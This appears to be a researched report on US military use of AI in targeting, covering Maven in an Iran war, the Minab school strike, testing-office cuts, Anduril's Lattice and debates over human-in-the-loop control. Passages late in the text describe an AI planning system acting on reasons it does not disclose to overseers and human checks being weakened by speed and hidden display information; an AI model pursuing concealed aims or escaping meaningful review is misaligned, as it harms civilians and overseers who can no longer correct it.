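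The Pentagon has confirmed that it used language models heavily, but not what it used them for. A spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that Maven's peak daily use rose 4,425 percent during the campaign, to about 45 times its earlier level, and at one point reached some 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The spokesperson said Maven could summarize intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. According to the publication's article *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the Iran conflict.

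O'Donnell's March 17 statement is therefore well supported if it refers to Maven and Claude as a combined system. The narrower claim, that a chatbot itself ranked targets, rests on anonymous and conflicting accounts.

Official figures on the system's performance should also be read with care. In his statement, Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and a page later with cutting the time needed to synchronize targeting "from weeks to hours". These may be different tasks, but he defined neither. He also said Maven had over 50,000 users. CSIS had estimated roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so that claim may have been too high.

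### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian officials had earlier put the toll at 175 or more. The mission attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

In the first detailed account, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry found Central Command had set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. A fence had separated them since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the agency's data still labeled the building a military target. Officials told the Times that they saw the mistake as human error and that new technology was unlikely to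 have caused it. A former senior defense official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades.

Later reports complicated that account. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a July letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the military had also ignored an analyst's concerns, and why the school had stayed on the target list for years after US intelligence warned that it should be removed.

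Bloomberg then reported that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. EconoTimes' summary of the investigation, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), noted that Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

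These accounts are compatible, because an outdated record could have entered Maven, which then recommended the site to officers who did not verify it. In that case, the Times' sources were right about where the error began but too quick to dismiss technology's role in what followed. None of these reports shows that a language model chose or ranked the school, so Minab is evidence about Maven as a whole and not about chatbots in particular.

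The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the findings were still unpublished on November 26. Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

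### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon had also reduced its capacity to test such systems independently. In *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (June 2025), O'Donnell wrote about cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office reviews the test designs, checks that the data support the results and reports to Congress.

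Hegseth ordered the cuts on May 28, 2025. O'Donnell reported that the staff would fall from 94 to about 45, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* gave the new total as 46. The order also ended the work of 100 to 200 contractors, so some critics put the loss at about 80 percent.

Hegseth justified the change by saying that the office did "redundant, nonessential" work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save about $300 million a year. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly agreed, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but burdensome and that scaling back its expanded role might make some sense. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, said that program managers and builders might not admit that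 their own testing was inadequate.

In August 2025 the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that a "comprehensive internal review" supported the cuts, but it provided no study or estimate of savings. It also sent a list of 251 programs under the office's oversight. Two days later, the office removed 94 of them from the list on its website and backdated the new version to late July, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025). The removed programs were worth at least $74.5 billion. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross named only a new Army aircraft and missile-warning satellites among them, so their letter does not show that AI programs lost oversight.

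The pressure to deploy AI quickly has since grown. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release and lets a new board waive testing rules not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry welcomed the removal of old barriers but argued that the Pentagon had not built enough capacity to evaluate what it was deploying. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI, but they said it neither assigned the work to an office nor funded it. Stanley said in May that his office, which is also responsible for the Maven Smart System, was diligently testing its algorithms.

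## Do human checks keep AI weapons under control?

A human check lets someone stop a strike, but it protects people only if that person has enough time and information to notice a mistake. The magazine's writers and sources disagree about how often that happens. O'Donnell's step-by-step account of an exercise he watched at Anduril's test site in November 2024 is a useful first example.

### What the operator decided at Anduril's test site

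The operator's job was to protect a base from a hostile drone.

| Step | What the software did | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|
| A truck drives toward the base | A camera tower marked it as a possible threat, shown as a dot, and Lattice proposed sending a surveillance drone | Whether to send it |
| The truck goes behind hills | The surveillance drone flew itself and kept the truck's position on the screen | Nothing |
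| Someone launches a drone from the truck | Lattice labeled it a threat and proposed sending an attack drone | Whether to send it |
| The attack drone approaches | It flew itself and locked on | Whether to ram the intruder (the exercise stopped before this click) |

The operator could refuse any of the three proposals, but he had little chance of catching a threat the tower missed. That seems a reasonable division of work when the target is an uncrewed drone flying at a base. It would have been much more dangerous if Lattice had proposed attacking the truck, because the operator couldn't tell from a dot on a screen who was driving.

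*We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril’s vision* explains that one soldier might currently turn a camera by hand to look for a drone, then message a second soldier who operates the weapon. The system would replace this process, which is slower but has two people consider the target.

Choosing what counts as urgent affects the operator's decision, even if Lattice Mesh only highlights urgent information, as Anduril says. An operator is unlikely to ask about a vehicle that never appears on the screen. Four days before the article came out, Anduril and Palantir announced that the military could use Lattice with Maven, which does propose how to strike a target.

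The US Army has since chosen Lattice to control weapons that shoot down drones, according to OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). NextGen Defense reported that in a seven-day trial in Arizona, Lattice connected a new sensor and a new weapon to "autonomously detect, track, and intercept" drones. That wording doesn't make clear whether a soldier approved each shot.

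### Weapons and advice have different rules

People arguing about human control often confuse two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon attacks without further approval, while a decision-support system advises a commander, who then orders the attack. Directive 3000.09 was written for weapons. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend it to decision-support systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Its version of the 2027 defense bill would require rules for AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force, including the choice of targets and weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change".

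The phrase "human in the loop" adds to the confusion because its meaning depends on how the loop is defined. In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) illustrates the problem with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but is only watching if it means keeping a safe distance. An official can therefore describe almost any system as having a human in the loop by defining the loop broadly enough. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human must do. He wants the Pentagon to require "meaningful human control" instead, established at several stages from development to use.

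### Weapons that choose their own targets

Nothing in the magazine's later coverage contradicts Emelia Probasco's 2024 statement that nobody was building an AI system to run an entire decision pipeline. Her claim that US policies would prevent one is weaker. The directive permits autonomous weapons, and ten months before O'Donnell published her claim, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, asked whether every autonomous decision would always have a human in the loop. DiNapoli quotes his answer, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

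Congress has not passed a law that clearly stops an AI weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in its letter to the armed services committees, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Hegseth told a House hearing in April that the military would soon have a command for autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

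American policy would not bind other countries. In November 2025, Helen Warrell of the Financial Times wrote in her exchange with O'Donnell that none of the current military uses of AI "involves full autonomy". That is now out of date. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, called these the first documented civilian deaths of their kind. The account relies on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. According to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), the drone used a small Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia but that buyers can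 get through resellers.

The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without people, while some experts consider them safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2022) makes a careful case for allowing such weapons in some circumstances, arguing that human control sometimes performs worse than none. The US Navy's Aegis system, for example, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. A commander decides in advance which kinds of threat it may attack by itself and which need approval. If a sailor had to approve every interception, a missile could reach the ship before the approval came.

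Her second argument is moral. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a man because he is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Another officer orders a defense system to attack anyone who meets the same conditions. If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two orders. She would judge the two methods by which one makes fewer mistakes.

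It is hard to know that the information is equally good. An officer watching one man might see him drop the launcher and raise his hands, which the second officer's order did not anticipate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy but warns that trained models can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Its main concern is proposals to extend autonomous targeting beyond tightly limited air defense to ground and urban combat. Davidovic's case is strong for a warship facing incoming missiles but much weaker for a city, where civilians and fighters may look alike and where nobody has published the comparison of error rates that her argument needs.

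### Can a person check the advice?

Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, told O'Donnell in April 2025 that when the military uses language models for advice, a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation". She argued that if a model draws on thousands of data points to reach a conclusion, nobody could go through them all to find out whether the conclusion is wrong.

One reply is that a person can often check a model's answer without retracing how the model reached it. Probasco gave Undark, an online science magazine, the simple example of software that flags a change in a satellite image, such as trucks where there were none before, for a human to check. She compared it to having AI play "Where's Waldo?", since finding Waldo takes a long time but confirming the find takes a second.

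A human check works when the answer is visible in the image. Khlaaf's objection is much stronger for judgments such as whether a man belongs to an armed group, or which of forty missile launchers to hit first. A photograph can't settle either question, so the reviewer has to trust the model or redo much of its work. In March 2026, a defense official described to O'Donnell a chatbot that would make this kind of judgment by ranking a list of targets.

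Davidovic describes another problem that can arise even when reviewers have plenty of time. She imagines a system that correctly identifies military targets, but testers keep rejecting targets that are next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers find that testers make fewer mistakes when they can't see the misleading object, so they remove it from the display. The system's measured accuracy improves, but its operators now see less that might make them disagree with it. A high rate of agreement between people and software may therefore show only that the developers have hidden information that would lead people to disagree.

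Uri Maoz, a neuroscientist who studies how intentions lead to actions, took the objection further in an April 2026 opinion piece for the magazine. He argued that overseers do not know what the system is "thinking", and that the debate about humans in the loop misses this more immediate danger. Suppose a planning system recommends bombing a bridge at eight in the morning. The officer sees a lawful target and a high chance of success, and approves, without knowing that the system chose the hour because wrecked commuter cars would block the road for longer. The officer would probably have refused if the system had stated this reason.

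Maoz proposes studying the intentions of AI systems as seriously as companies now work on their abilities. He wants researchers to combine methods for examining a model's internal workings with neuroscience research on human intentions, and he wants testing to cover a system's aims as well as its performance.

This research could take years, but officers can address part of the problem sooner. An officer who separately estimates how many civilians will be on the bridge at eight will find the danger, whatever the system's reasons were. Checking a strike's likely effects this way requires people with time and training, and Bloomberg's reporting on the Minab school strike suggests that they were missing there. Maoz's argument applies both to advice and to autonomous weapons, but an autonomous weapon does not allow this check before each attack.

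### The time left for checking

O'Donnell raised a simpler objection in his March 16 column on OpenAI and Iran. He asked how AI makes targeting faster if people really check everything it produces.

AI can speed up targeting by saving time on work other than human checks. An analyst might spend hours searching drone footage for a launcher, but only a minute confirming one that software has found. If people once spent nearly all their time assembling data, as Maven's founding director estimated, software could save much of that time. So faster targeting doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check. But commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets, in which case each target may get the same amount of attention as before, or less.

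The first day of the Iran war shows why the total is hard to interpret. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Just Security, a law and policy publication, asked how much scrutiny each could realistically have received. That can't be determined from the average, because many teams work at once and planners had compiled targets in Iran for years. It would be more useful to know how many minutes a qualified person spent on each target, including before the war, and how many targets they rejected, but the Pentagon has published neither figure.

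Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, write that when software produces decisions faster than people can consider them, people tend to approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without following the normal procedure, or change the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. Each response lets targets continue through the system and leaves a human formally in charge. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise warns that speed and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, weaken human judgment.

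These critics agree about the problem but disagree sharply about the solution. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable, and that an AI designed to limit harm to people might even make more compassionate choices than a rushed officer. Khlaaf thinks the speed itself is the mistake. In AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, she calls it "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate the models are. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further and asks companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. Hill and Gerras are right that an army that pauses to check may lose to one that doesn't, at least in a fight between drone swarms, but that is a poor reason to rush a strike on a building that has stood in the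 same place for years.

At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, on September 16, 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not amount to control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warnings covered both software that identifies and recommends targets and weapons that attack by themselves.

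The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics center, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' concerns than of how officers work. One witness, the ethicist Joe Chapa, had published an essay in 2024 asking people to stop saying "human-in-the-loop". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that commanders insist AI supports the kill chain and humans make the final decision to strike. The critics argue that a person can make the final decision and still have little influence over it.

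### Warrell and O'Donnell on precision

The strongest argument for using AI in targeting is that it could make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. Probasco told O'Donnell in 2024 that more data and the ability to process it could improve accuracy and precision. His article also cited Human Rights Watch, which had concluded that Israel's AI targeting tools relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

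Warrell and O'Donnell discussed this question in their November 2025 exchange. Warrell opened by imagining a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2027. In her scenario, autonomous drones overwhelm the island's air defenses, AI-run cyberattacks cut off power and communications, and a disinformation campaign weakens the world's response. She then argued that such scenarios make it easy to lose sight of what the technology can do, and quoted Anthony King, a war scholar at the University of Exeter, who considers the complete automation of war an illusion.

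Warrell's main example of AI targeting was Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify about 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. Lavender counts as decision support because officers approved the strikes. Warrell acknowledged that it could reproduce biases in its data, but added that soldiers are biased too. One Israeli intelligence officer had said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

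That comparison is fair only if the officers actually checked the targets. Hill and Gerras quote another user of Lavender who spent "20 seconds for each target" and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. If this user's account is accurate, there was almost none of the human judgment that was supposed to correct the biases in Lavender's data.

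Warrell wrote that regulation must keep pace with the technology. She quoted Keith Dear, a former British officer who runs an AI forecasting company. Dear thinks existing law is enough, because the commander who deploys a system is responsible for what it does. Warrell asked O'Donnell whether some opposition to military AI was really opposition to war.

O'Donnell answered that some of the sharpest critics know war well, such as Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and engineering professer who warns that language models will make serious mistakes in military settings. He put more weight than Warrell on the industry's incentives, since AI companies need to recover the enormous cost of their models and the Pentagon has a lot of money to spend. He also doubted that precision would reduce deaths, because the drone war in Afghanistan may have shown that making strikes cheaper leads to more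 strikes.

Both writers distrusted the companies' promises and wanted closer scrutiny. Warrell was more worried that an arms race would rush weapons into use without public debate, and more open to the idea that AI might improve on human judgment. O'Donnell doubted that benefit. His caution is reasonable, because if AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but let a military carry out ten times as many strikes, the military would hit five times as many wrong targets.
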